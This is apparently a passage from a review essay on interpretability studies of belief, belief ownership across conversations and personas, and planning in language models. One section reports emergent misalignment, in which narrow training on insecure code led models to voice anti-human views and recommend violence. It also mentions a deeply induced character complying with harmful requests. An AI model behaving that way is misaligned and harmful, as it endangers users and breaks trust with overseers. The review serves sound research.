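which is positive when *p* is above one third. A model that wants points should therefore accept the bet whenever it thinks disease is more than one-third likely. Two other prompts imply the same cutoff. One gives a threshold of 33.3 per cent directly, and the other says that missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one.

For the tests on unfamiliar framings, Smolin and Wilder put the implied cutoff *τ* into the formula:

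logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)].

Suppose *α* is 0 and the model's degree of belief is 0.5. The odds of disease are then 1, twice the cutoff's odds of ½, so by the formula the odds of accepting the bet are 2 to the power *β*. The model accepts 67 per cent of the time if *β* is 1 and 97 per cent if *β* is 5. For a patient with *z* = 0.2, those figures fall to 33 and 3 per cent. Stronger models' choices came closer to switching at a threshold.

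Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing. For example, a model might call an event 60 per cent likely and still refuse a bet on it at 2:1. Smolin and Wilder say the model may still have a belief, since the same number may determine both answers through different cutoffs. A person who dislikes gambling might answer the same way. These effects were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cutoffs Smolin and Wilder plot.

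For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least about single yes-or-no questions like these. But it reveals little about the mechanism. If 16 doctors from the same medical school each answered one of the questions about every patient, one number per patient would predict their answers well, because they would all respond to the same chart in similar ways. Yet no single state in anyone's head would produce all 16 answers. A model could likewise work out the risk afresh for each prompt, and Smolin and Wilder's prompts allowed this by asking for its reasoning before its answer.

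### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities even if those probabilities are inconsistent with one another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models' stated probabilities were consistent and whether their decisions followed them. The tests covered four medical tasks and four models: DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning.

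If a stated probability captures everything the model knows about a patient's condition, an observer should learn nothing more about that condition from the model's decision. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision did add information. For example, if a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of being ill but diagnoses only one, and tends to pick the one who is ill, its decisions draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and in one they clearly did not.

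Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model puts the risk at 40 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for non-smokers, it should put the risk for the whole group at 25 per cent. The models' estimates were typically much further from such implied figures than an ordinary statistical predictor's, and models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do better on this one. Even passing every test would not rule out deception, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass them too.

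Probabilities should also change correctly as evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. The model's updates were nearly Bayesian with some methods, but with others it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. If so, a model that applies Bayes' theorem correctly will still carry the errors in that picture into its conclusions, and departing from the theorem can improve its results.

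How coherent a model's beliefs are also depends on the model and the setting. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Models that answered without reasoning still updated inaccurately.

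These findings are evidence against describing a model's beliefs as one consistent set of probabilities. They are only weak evidence that models lack beliefs in the everyday sense, because the probabilities people assign are also inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder make the same point about framing effects and mismatches between what people say and do.

### Information that does not reach the action

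In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. To reach the goal, it had to collect a key and pass a locked door. At each of 3,194 steps, the model saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

Before the model began reasoning, probes on its activations detected with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent for the key and 88.6 per cent for the door. A third probe placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent of the time after.

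To see whether the model acted on this information, Okcu and colleagues first estimated from its choices how much it valued each possible state of the maze. They then calculated

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(state after *a*′)] − E[*g*(state after *a*)],

where *a* is the action the model took, *a*′ ranges over the four directions and *g* is the estimated value. The average E covers all the states the model might be in, weighted by the probes' readings. If the model took the best action by its own decoded beliefs and inferred values, *R* is zero. The average *R* was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning thus brought its actions closer to what the decoded beliefs recommended, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked.

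The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's choices in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of *R* may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's values. The prompt also stated whether the model had the key, so the probe for the key may have detected little more than a copy of the input.

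Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices. They stopped it partway through its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice direction was correct, and made it choose immediately. It switched to that direction every time if the probability of the action it would eventually have taken was below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random vector. Replacing the whole activation state over the last 12 reasoning tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8 per cent of cases.

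Okcu and colleagues warn that, despite this result, the model may still use the information. They chose where to edit because that place revealed how firmly the model had decided, so they did not test whether changing the model's representation of its own location would change its route. The effect of the added sentence suggests that when a model reasons in writing, the text itself partly guides its actions. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers agreed more closely when they came after the same written reasoning.

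In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) edited internal states that represented the situation. Three open models played simple games against an opponent with fixed habits, and probes usually recovered those habits more accurately than the models could state them. The researchers then shifted the activations towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70 per cent of trials, this moved the model's choices closer to those it made against an opponent who really played that way, where chance would give 50 per cent. In a poker game, the same kind of edit did no better than chance on gpt-oss-20b.

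Sobotka and colleagues calculate that the models would have scored higher in about 95 per cent of the simple games by playing the best reply to their own decoded beliefs. That figure overstates the gap, partly because it counts any gain, however small. It also includes games in which beliefs about the opponent don't matter. In the sample game they print, one action gives 9.6 or 7.9 points and the other 4.2 or 4.4, so the first is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are drawn at random, as theirs were, this is true of about half of all games. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has made a mistake, but the mistake isn't a failure to use a belief about its opponent. The models also favoured whichever action was labelled "A". Still, Llama 3.1 70B's play was only about a third of the way from random to optimal, although its decoded beliefs were good enough for nearly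 optimal play.

### Knowing what a user meant

A belief produces action only together with a desire, so a model can fail to act on a belief because it has a different desire. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a case where this could happen. Users showed a model something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Their messages ended with the same words, but an earlier sentence made clear whether they wanted appreciation or criticism.

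A probe told the two intentions apart perfectly in all six models, even with phrasings it had not been trained on. Yet three of the models still often gave feedback to users who only wanted appreciation. They respected that wish 57 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for the other three. When Kwon steered the three along a related direction, usually in a later layer, the rate rose to between 85 and 98 per cent. The steering also suppressed criticism that users had asked for. In one model, the share of replies giving it fell from 77 per cent to 7 per cent.

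The models clearly carried information about what the user wanted, but it doesn't follow that they had a belief they failed to use. Someone can know that a friend wants praise and offer advice anyway. Training may have given these models a strong tendency to suggest improvements, and Kwon allows that differences in this tendency could explain why only some of them ignored the user's wish. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second study led by Yamin, in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting those users specified. A researcher who measures only belief and action will count such cases as failures of belief.

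### Comparing the studies

| Study | Models | Task | Written reasoning first? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | One-off judgements in three domains | Yes | One number predicts strong models well and weak ones poorly |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout | Medical diagnosis | Varied by model | Stated probabilities leave something out, but little in the strongest models |
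| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Moving through a maze | Tested with and without | Actions fit decoded beliefs better after reasoning |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Three open models, 20 to 70 billion parameters | Games against other players | No, in the simple games | Models play worse than their decoded beliefs would allow |
| Kwon | Six open models, about 3 to 14 billion parameters | Replying to a user | No | Three models often ignore an intention that probes can read |

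The results conflict less than they seem to. Sobotka and colleagues tested two of the same models as Smolin and Wilder, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and neither is among the strongest in Smolin and Wilder's set. Sobotka and colleagues also had models answer immediately in their games, whereas Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned first. When Sobotka and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

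The studies also measure different things. Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's choices can be predicted from its beliefs, while Sobotka and colleagues test whether its choices are the best ones given those beliefs. A model that accepts a 2:1 bet only when it thinks the event is at least 60 per cent likely is perfectly predictable, but it turns down many bets that it should expect to profit from on average.

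Better models can still recognise that a fact has changed without fully using the revision. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on revised medical facts, and all of them recognised revisions more often than they fully used them. In the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was still 20.1 percentage points. The everyday concept of belief allows some gap of this kind, because people too can accept a correction and go on working from old habits.

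Strong models therefore meet the requirement that beliefs guide action when a one-off decision directly concerns what they believe. The evidence is less favourable when a belief has to carry over to its many consequences, or when a model must act without reasoning. The everyday concept of belief already allows for people who don't act on what they know, so these gaps are more a reason to describe how far a belief guides action than to introduce a new concept.

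### From "no single variable" to "no belief"

Editing activations has had only weak effects, and researchers who looked for a single internal variable that guides a language model's actions have not found one. Concluding from this that language models have no beliefs requires also assuming that the search would have found such a variable if it existed, and that a belief has to be a single variable.

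In Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the user's intention perfectly at layer 24, but steering there raised the rate at which the model respected users' wishes only from 65 to 67 per cent. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 per cent. Anyone who had stopped at layer 24 would have concluded that the information had no effect on the model's behaviour.

Sobotka and colleagues consider whether a richer representation, spread across the network, governs the model's actions, with their probes capturing only part of it. They argue that the accurate information is still easily accessible, because later components begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does. A model that plays badly has therefore failed to use information available to it. This supports their claim about a gap in performance. But a representationalist requires a belief to have a causal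 role that merely available information lacks. If changing a state barely alters what the model does, the representationalist should doubt that this state is the belief, which may be elsewhere or spread over several states.

The second assumption is also doubtful. Neither interpretationists nor functionalists need a belief to be a single variable, and even a representationalist can follow Egan in accepting that a belief may have no location of its own. So failing to find a single variable does not show that there is no belief. A single number that predicts many answers also need not correspond to any single state, as the 16 doctors illustrate.

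Few studies have combined the two kinds of evidence so far. Some of the best predictions are for OpenAI's recent models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, while most of the interventions used smaller open models. A researcher could combine the two by choosing an open model whose decisions *z* predicts well, training a probe to read *z* instead of the truth, then raising the decoded value for one patient and asking all 16 questions again. If the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions all shifted by the amounts that Smolin and Wilder's formula predicts, the model would have an internal state that does what a belief is supposed to do. If only the stated probability moved, the state behind the model's words would be different from the one behind its decisions, and researchers would need to split "what the model believes" into two concepts.

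## Who holds the belief: model, conversation or persona

In the earlier example, a chatbot leaves walnuts out of a recipe because the user has mentioned a nut allergy. It is not obvious what holds the belief that the user is allergic. The belief is not stored in the weights, it is absent from other conversations that use the same weights, and a different computer may produce each reply. If a waiter did the same for a customer, the belief would clearly be the waiter's, because the waiter has one body and one memory and would still have the belief after moving to another table.

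### The candidate owners

Philosophers call this the individuation problem, the question of which processes in and around a language model belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it arises even for someone who regards talk of a chatbot's mind as a useful fiction, since that person must still decide what the fiction is about. What we should say about the allergy depends on which of the main candidates for the mind we choose.

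| Candidate | What it is | Does it believe the user is allergic? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the architecture and weights define | No | It behaves too differently across conversations to have one set of beliefs |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | Only while it handles this conversation | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
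| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation, on any hardware | Yes | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | Yes, even if the service switches models | A new model cannot use the old one's internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Yes, until the persona changes | The next persona inherits its memories |
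| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in every conversation | In this conversation but not in others | It can hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations |

David Chalmers discussed most of these candidates in 2025. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he wants the owner of a belief to do the actual processing, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have, and form a single system. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and the hardware because one step may run in New York and the next in Texas. He settles on the thread, which continues even when a service switches the conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model.

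The abstract of Chalmers's *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University describes these threads as at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". According to the abstract, the lecture would also draw parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts another comparison that Chalmers makes in response to the worry about hardware. An online shopping cart may depend on computers around the world, but it is still a real cart that keeps its contents.

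Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) take an interpretationist approach, on which something has beliefs and desires if ascribing a coherent and fairly simple set of them predicts its behavior well. They reject the model as a whole as the holder of beliefs because no such set predicts its behavior across all conversations. They think the instance in a single conversation is a much better candidate, because an observer can usually predict its behavior by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and has whatever goals the prompt gives it.

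Jonathan Birch (2025) denies that anything in a chatbot conversation lasts long enough to hold a belief. A person's memories, beliefs and character connect one moment of mental life with the next. Between two steps of a chatbot conversation, Birch finds only the transcript and the similarity of the weights, which he considers too weak a connection to sustain a mind. He therefore describes the character users seem to be talking to as a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street (2026) reply that such a character can have a mind and be psychologically continuous even if its processing is distributed. Which side is right depends partly on what the network carries from one token to the next.

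### What passes from one token to the next

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing to the keys and values that the network stores for each token and that later tokens draw on. Their count of these links for a prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B is

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links.

At 128 numbers per link, that makes about 8.2 million numbers. They may include features for facts that came up much earlier, such as the allergy.

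The size of this figure doesn't refute Birch, because the network computes its keys and values from the transcript and the weights, and they contain no information that those two lack. It matters more whether the network depends on the stored states as people depend on memory, or could do just as well by recomputing everything from the text.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation that had drawn the model into describing itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored keys and values at the positions of the model's own words by about 15 per cent along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant character. They asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with it, a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, a score for how far the answers departed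 from the ordinary assistant fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

The text and weights were the same in both versions, so something else must also connect one reply with the next. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary, and the edit changed the model's character rather than a particular belief. Still, the results are good evidence that the stored states perform some of the functions of memory.

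They also use this mechanism to argue against Chalmers's threads. A new model cannot use the old model's keys and values, so it has to process the whole transcript and build its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then has a new mind. In the allergy example, this makes little practical difference, because the new model will process the same message and probably avoid walnuts too. It matters more for anything the old model had computed but not written down, which the new model may compute differently or not at all. When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the service usually also rebuilds the keys and values, but they are almost identical.

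An interpretationist may care less about the change of encoding. If the behaviour before and after the change fits one set of beliefs, the thread is still a good unit for prediction. Whether threads or virtual instances hold beliefs is therefore partly the older question of whether a belief is an internal state or a pattern in behaviour.

### Five lines of reasoning about one case

If each conversation has its own beliefs, two conversations that start from the same facts could end up with different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had found that one hidden number predicts many of a strong model's answers to a case. They then tested whether that number belongs to the model or to the conversation.

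They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, such as a game of Werewolf, they had the model reason about the unknown fact in five separate runs without asking it to settle on a number. They then continued each run five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each of their three domains. For the answers to a single case, they calculated

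share explained by reasoning = variance between the five runs / total variance.

Typically, about half of the variation between answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce, and the rest came from chance differences after that point.

Smolin and Wilder also asked each run all 16 of their questions. A run's stated probabilities predicted its own decisions better than another run's decisions on the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Predictions across runs still usually had some success. The weights evidently give all the runs a similar starting point, from which each run's reasoning then diverges.

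A doctor who assessed the same patient on five mornings, with no memory of the earlier ones, might also give five different estimates. But a doctor ordinarily has one current estimate, while all five runs of the model can exist at once, and no run's estimate represents what the model thinks better than another's. When runs give different estimates, "the model believes the risk is 40 per cent" can at best describe an average.

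### Facts that invert during a conversation

One might expect a model's truth direction to be steadier than its estimate of a risk. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer and half with "no". They then gave the model each question with each answer already filled in, and trained a probe on its activations at the word "yes" or "no" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Their main measure was

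margin = Σ [probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer],

added up over all the questions. A positive margin means that the model represents the factual answers as the more factual ones, and a negative margin means that it has them the wrong way round.

The first version of the probe failed when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model began giving reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for basic science. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, still labelled by the facts, so that it had to find a direction that the instruction did not reverse.

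They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", turned negative. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.)

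The model's accuracy followed the same pattern. It fell only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions in both conversations, but from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on questions about consciousness and from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

Three further tests help show what had changed. The margin also inverted when Gemma itself took part in a conversation about consciousness, so the effect did not depend on replaying someone else's words. The margin changed much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story on request, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated.

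Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. The scripted argument is their best evidence, because a believer who weighed the arguments would probably not reverse position every time the speaker changed. The replayed conversations are weaker evidence, because a model that really formed beliefs from its context would also form them from a replayed one.

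Another explanation is that the question changed its meaning. In "Do you experience qualia?", "you" refers to a different character on each turn of the scripted argument. If one character is conscious and the other is not, "yes" and "no" can both be right without any change of belief. This would not explain an inversion on questions about chakras themselves, where the facts are the same whoever is speaking.

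The researchers acknowledge that they tested few conversations and read the activations only after the answer was in place, so they could not show that the inverted state causes anything. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 14B they could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the subtler questions unreliably even without a conversation.

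### Training that changes the whole character

Training can also change a model's character. In 2025 Jan Betley was training GPT-4o to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment and happened to ask the model about its own alignment, meaning how well its aims fit human ones. The reply was that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which its replies sometimes contained anti-human views and recommendations of violence in conversations unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which narrow training shifts a model's behaviour across unrelated subjects.

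Beckmann and Butlin review the research that set out to explain it. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the activations:

*v* = average activation when showing the trait − average activation when suppressing it.

Such a direction is a persona vector. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations makes a model behave more maliciously, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues found that they could use these vectors to predict and control the changes in character that narrow training causes. In separate experiments that year, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports shifted models in closely related directions.

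Researchers have found that models trained narrowly on a few thousand examples of bad code will name Hitler when asked whom they would invite to dinner. The code examples could hardly have taught them this, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the material for such answers was already in the weights and that the persona vector controls access to it. Training produces a general shift towards malice because that is easier to learn than a rule that applies only to code.

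To map the characters that models can adopt, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as each of 275 characters, including a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and averaged the activations for each character. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 directions to account for as much in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from characters like the ordinary assistant to fantastical ones. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this space of characters contains a few stable regions to which models tend to return, though they acknowledge that the evidence for separate regions is only partial. They use the word "persona" only for the characters in those regions.

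*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) examines whether giving a model a new character also gives it new beliefs. The researchers used 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that the ether transmits light waves. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a character scored perfectly on their measure of identity, but hardly changed how the model represented these claims. They then compared three kinds of training. For each, they set the probe's average score for false statements at 0 and its average for true ones at 1, and measured how far false claims moved towards 1. They also challenged the model after it asserted a false claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and tested whether it used the claim in later reasoning.

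| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The intensive method starts from a written account of the character's outlook and also trains the model on descriptions of itself in that character. It made the model deny modern facts more often as well, by 37.5 percentage points.

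The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the shift for emergent misalignment was measured on claims that deny or defend historical atrocities rather than on outdated science. The researchers also had to train new probes for that case, because the emergent misalignment training had rotated the truth direction. But the same pattern appeared in behaviour. Models with only light character training often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

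A misaligned model behaves that way only some of the time. After the training, Llama gave clearly misaligned replies to 6 per cent of open-ended questions, up from none, and two smaller models did so 10 and 12.6 per cent of the time. If a malicious persona holds the new beliefs, then in most conversations it is either absent or present but not apparent in the replies.

These findings seem to conflict with the inversions in Gemma, where playing a role alone reversed the margin. The difference may come from the questions, since Darwin's ether is not a fact about the speaker, or from the models and probes. Running both probes on the same conversations would help identify the cause. Beckmann and Butlin take the Gemma result to show that truth representations depend on the persona. But a stable persona should resist being displaced, and in the scripted argument the representations changed with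 every speaker, which looks more like a change of role.

### The character and the network behind it

Anthropic's account of what it calls the persona selection model includes a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued before it was trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants, but that doesn't mean the network itself wants the job. The desire is David's only in the sense that Hamlet's suspicions are Hamlet's.

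The assistant may be another character that the network portrays, but its beliefs have effects outside any story. When the assistant leaves out the walnuts, a real person avoids an allergic reaction. So a character's beliefs are not necessarily merely fictional just because a network is portraying the character. A better test is to change the character while keeping the evidence the same. A belief that disappears with the character belonged to that character, while one that stays and continues to guide what the system does belonged to something the characters share.

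In the allergy case, the mechanism suggests the second result. Suppose the conversation drifts until the chatbot claims to be a conscious spirit, and the user then asks for another recipe. The new persona can still draw on the keys and values from earlier in the conversation, so it should still leave out the walnuts. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar point with Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and most people think he remained the same person.

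Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They forced Qwen3 32B to stay close to the ordinary assistant character while it wrote, and measured its activations along the assistant direction while it read the user's messages. Those activations were nearly the same as without the intervention. The persona seems to be active mainly when the model writes, and during the user's turns the network may use the same direction to represent the user. If so, no persona is active when the network reads about the allergy.

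It makes more sense to attribute values and general outlook to a persona. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who grows attached to a character, which they call Aura, and loses the account. The user can steer a new conversation in the same direction and get a character with Aura's manner and preferences, but it will have no information about their earlier conversations. Perhaps Aura's personality belongs to a persona that many conversations share, while its beliefs about this user belonged to the conversation that ended. Different mental states of one system could then belong to different entities, which hardly ever happens with people.

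### Naming the owner

Anyone who ascribes a belief to a language model therefore needs to know how far the belief extends, but does not always need to state it. If a model gives the same answer about the capital of France across conversations and characters, we can simply say that the model believes it. In the allergy example, we should add "in this conversation". We should add "as this persona" only where a change of persona would remove the belief, as may be true of some beliefs that emergent misalignment produces. If the model is only lightly playing Darwin, even "as this persona" overstates the model's belief, and it is more accurate to say that Darwin, as the model portrays him, believes in the ether.

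People already make some of these distinctions. An actor playing Macbeth speaks of a dagger in the air but doesn't believe there is one, and will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire. Some models show the same separation between performer and character. According to 2026 work that Beckmann and Butlin cite, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model complies if researchers have induced the character more deeply. The second model is more like a person who has converted to new beliefs than an actor playing a part.

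Fragmented belief is a closer parallel to a model whose conversations disagree. David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this picture on different occasions, but once he noticed the conflict he could correct it, because all the parts were his. Normally no process compares two conversations with the same model, and in that respect they are more like two people with the same education than two fragments of one mind. If one user tells the model that a meeting has moved to Tuesday and another says Wednesday, each conversation may be internally consistent, and the conflict between them goes unnoticed.

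The concept of belief can accommodate this if we drop the assumption that all of a system's beliefs have the same lasting owner, though each belief must still belong to something. If a probe indicates that a model believes it is being tested, the finding then applies only to that conversation. An auditor would have to repeat the reading across other conversations and personas before ascribing the belief to the model.

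## Whether preparing later output counts as having a plan

Someone who plans to be in Leeds by noon has settled on a destination and chooses a train accordingly. They might change their mind, but they don't weigh Leeds against York again at every station. Language models also prepare for later output, and researchers often call this planning. The word covers at least three different abilities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

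### Three things called planning

A model may simply carry information that will be useful later. Researchers test for this by training a probe to predict a later word from the activations at an earlier position. Ma and Rui (2026) used such probes in *Where's the Plan?*. In ordinary prose, the probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. At the end of a rhyming couplet's first line, they predicted the rhyme far better, although it was on average just as far away. Ma and Rui call such states "planning-compatible", because a system can have them without planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only ever outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan.

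A model may also represent a future outcome that shapes the steps towards it. Hanna and Ameisen require the representation to cause the outcome, which they call forward planning, and to cause a context in which the outcome fits, which they call backward planning. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" before it writes "is". Removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" afterwards. This would still not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. To show backward planning, a researcher has to change the represented outcome and check that the words leading up to it change to fit the new one.

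Finally, a model may compare alternatives before choosing one. To show this, a researcher needs evidence that the network represents several options and evaluates them, and that the evaluation determines which one it uses. Finding two candidate words active at once is not enough, since both may be active only because they are likely. A better test is to make one option worse and see whether the network drops it before acting on it.

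### A rhyme prepared before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

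When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, those features had activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Without them, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that led up to "habit". This effect of the planned rhyme on the words before it is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

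The researchers also tested where they had to intervene. They suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

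The 70 per cent figure measures how well the model can write towards an ending imposed by someone else, not how often it prepares one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but the experiment did not show the model comparing them.

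### How common such planning is

Other models can complete the same couplet without preparing the rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. No feature met all these conditions, and the features for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word.

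The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

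Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already have "accountant" prepared. Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". This also worked in the middle-sized models, so they seem to have an early version of the same mechanism.

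Couplets were harder, and the larger Qwen models usually wrote most of the second line without much preparation, then attended to the first line for the sound to match as the end approached. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

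Ordinary training may give models little reason to get better at planning. If a model in training predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is still given "an" when it predicts the next word, so the mistake has little effect on its later predictions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage more planning, because an early mistake stays in the text the model has to continue.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, were much more positive, concluding that planning occurs in all 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer each model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between the average activations for the two rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line.

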